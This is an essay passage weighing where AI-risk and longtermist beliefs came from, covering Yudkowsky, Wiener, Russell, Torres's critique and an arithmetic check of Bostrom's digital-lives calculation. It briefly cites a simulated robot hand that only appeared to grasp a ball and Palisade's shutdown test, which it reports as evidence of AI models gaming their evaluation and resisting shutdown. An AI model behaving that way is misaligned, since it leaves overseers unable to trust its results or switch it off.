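Most Extropians had no wish to believe that a capable AI may pursue goals its makers didn't intend. They were optimists who wanted technology to advance faster, and Yudkowsky had planned his life around building a superintelligence. He came to the conclusion slowly and had to give up those plans, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. A suspicious reader could answer that the new belief gave him an even grander role, since people who hope to save the world have a motive to think it is in danger.

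The claim doesn't depend on knowing what he was thinking. Norbert Wiener made it in 1960, long before the Extropians existed. Bristow and colleagues trace the roots of alignment work to mid-twentieth-century control theory. Stuart Russell came to the worry through computer science, but he later quoted Wiener so often that the two shouldn't count as fully independent sources.

Experiments help even more. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball would have behaved the same way whatever its programmers thought about the singularity. Many people who test AI models come from the circles that Gebru and Torres criticise, and they choose which situations to test. But others can change the set-up and rerun the test, as two researchers at Google DeepMind did with Palisade's shutdown test.

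These results support the word "may", but they don't establish Yudkowsky's much stronger belief that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. No one can test this by experiment, so the belief rests on a long chain of judgements. An outsider who can't assess them all has to rely partly on the people who made them, so it's fair to ask how much those people learned from one another and whether anyone who disagreed stayed to argue. The history of eugenics can't settle how likely uncontrollable AI is, which Bristow and colleagues identify as one of the root disagreements between the two camps.

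### Future digital lives

Torres's favourite example of longtermist reasoning is a calculation by Bostrom. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives, then cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth, in Bostrom's words, "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives".

One per cent of 10^52 is 10^50, and the cut in risk is 10^-20, so the expected gain is 10^30 lives. A hundred billion times a billion is only 10^20, so the quoted comparison is ten billion times too small. Correcting it makes no difference to the argument, which is a reason for unease, because a conclusion that stays the same after a ten-billionfold change in the answer doesn't really depend on the numbers.

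The calculation also assumes that digital minds would be conscious, that creating a happy person is about as good as saving one, and that very small probabilities should count in full. And it assumes that somebody can tell whether an action lowers the risk by 10^-20 or raises it by the same amount. Researchers might one day learn something about consciousness in computers, but no experiment could show that an unborn person's happiness counts as much as a living person's survival.

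Independent discovery also does little to support the moral premise that possible future people matter. Utilitarian philosophers argued for it long before anyone proposed uploading such people, so transhumanists didn't invent it. But other philosophers, also independently, concluded that we have a duty to make people happy and no duty to create happy people. Wiener and Russell reached the same worry about machines from different starting points, but there is no comparable agreement about the value of people who don't exist yet.

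If Torres is right about the 2000s, there is also some reason to suspect that transhumanists would have believed the claim anyway. They already wanted a posthuman future for themselves, and under the new ethics, bringing it about was the most important thing anyone could do. Bostrom's idea of existential risk partly reflects this desire, since his 2002 paper counted a future in which people live on but never become posthuman as an existential risk. Many people would find that future acceptable, so a reader who knows where the term came from is more likely to notice the assumption behind it.

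The opposite view is open to the same suspicion. People now alive have an obvious interest in believing that they matter most, and would probably believe it whether or not it was true. Brennan points out that most of us give some weight to people who don't exist yet when we worry about the climate a century from now. So the origins of the claim about digital lives can't refute it, but with no experiment or agreement among independent thinkers to support it, the claim depends entirely on the moral argument.

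People disagree about how far anyone acts on it. Torres told Sirius that the brother of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had discussed with a colleague buying the island nation of Nauru so that effective altruists could survive a disaster that killed up to 99.9 per cent of humanity. Brennan answers that large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between people alive today and future generations, and that philosophers mostly treat calculations like Bostrom's as paradoxes whose conclusions they want to avoid.

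People can worry about AI without counting digital lives. A 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Brennan notes that people who fear advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100, within the lifetimes of many people already born. The archive shows that when Bostrom argued in December 1998 that a superintelligence might not be moral, he wanted to protect people who were already alive.
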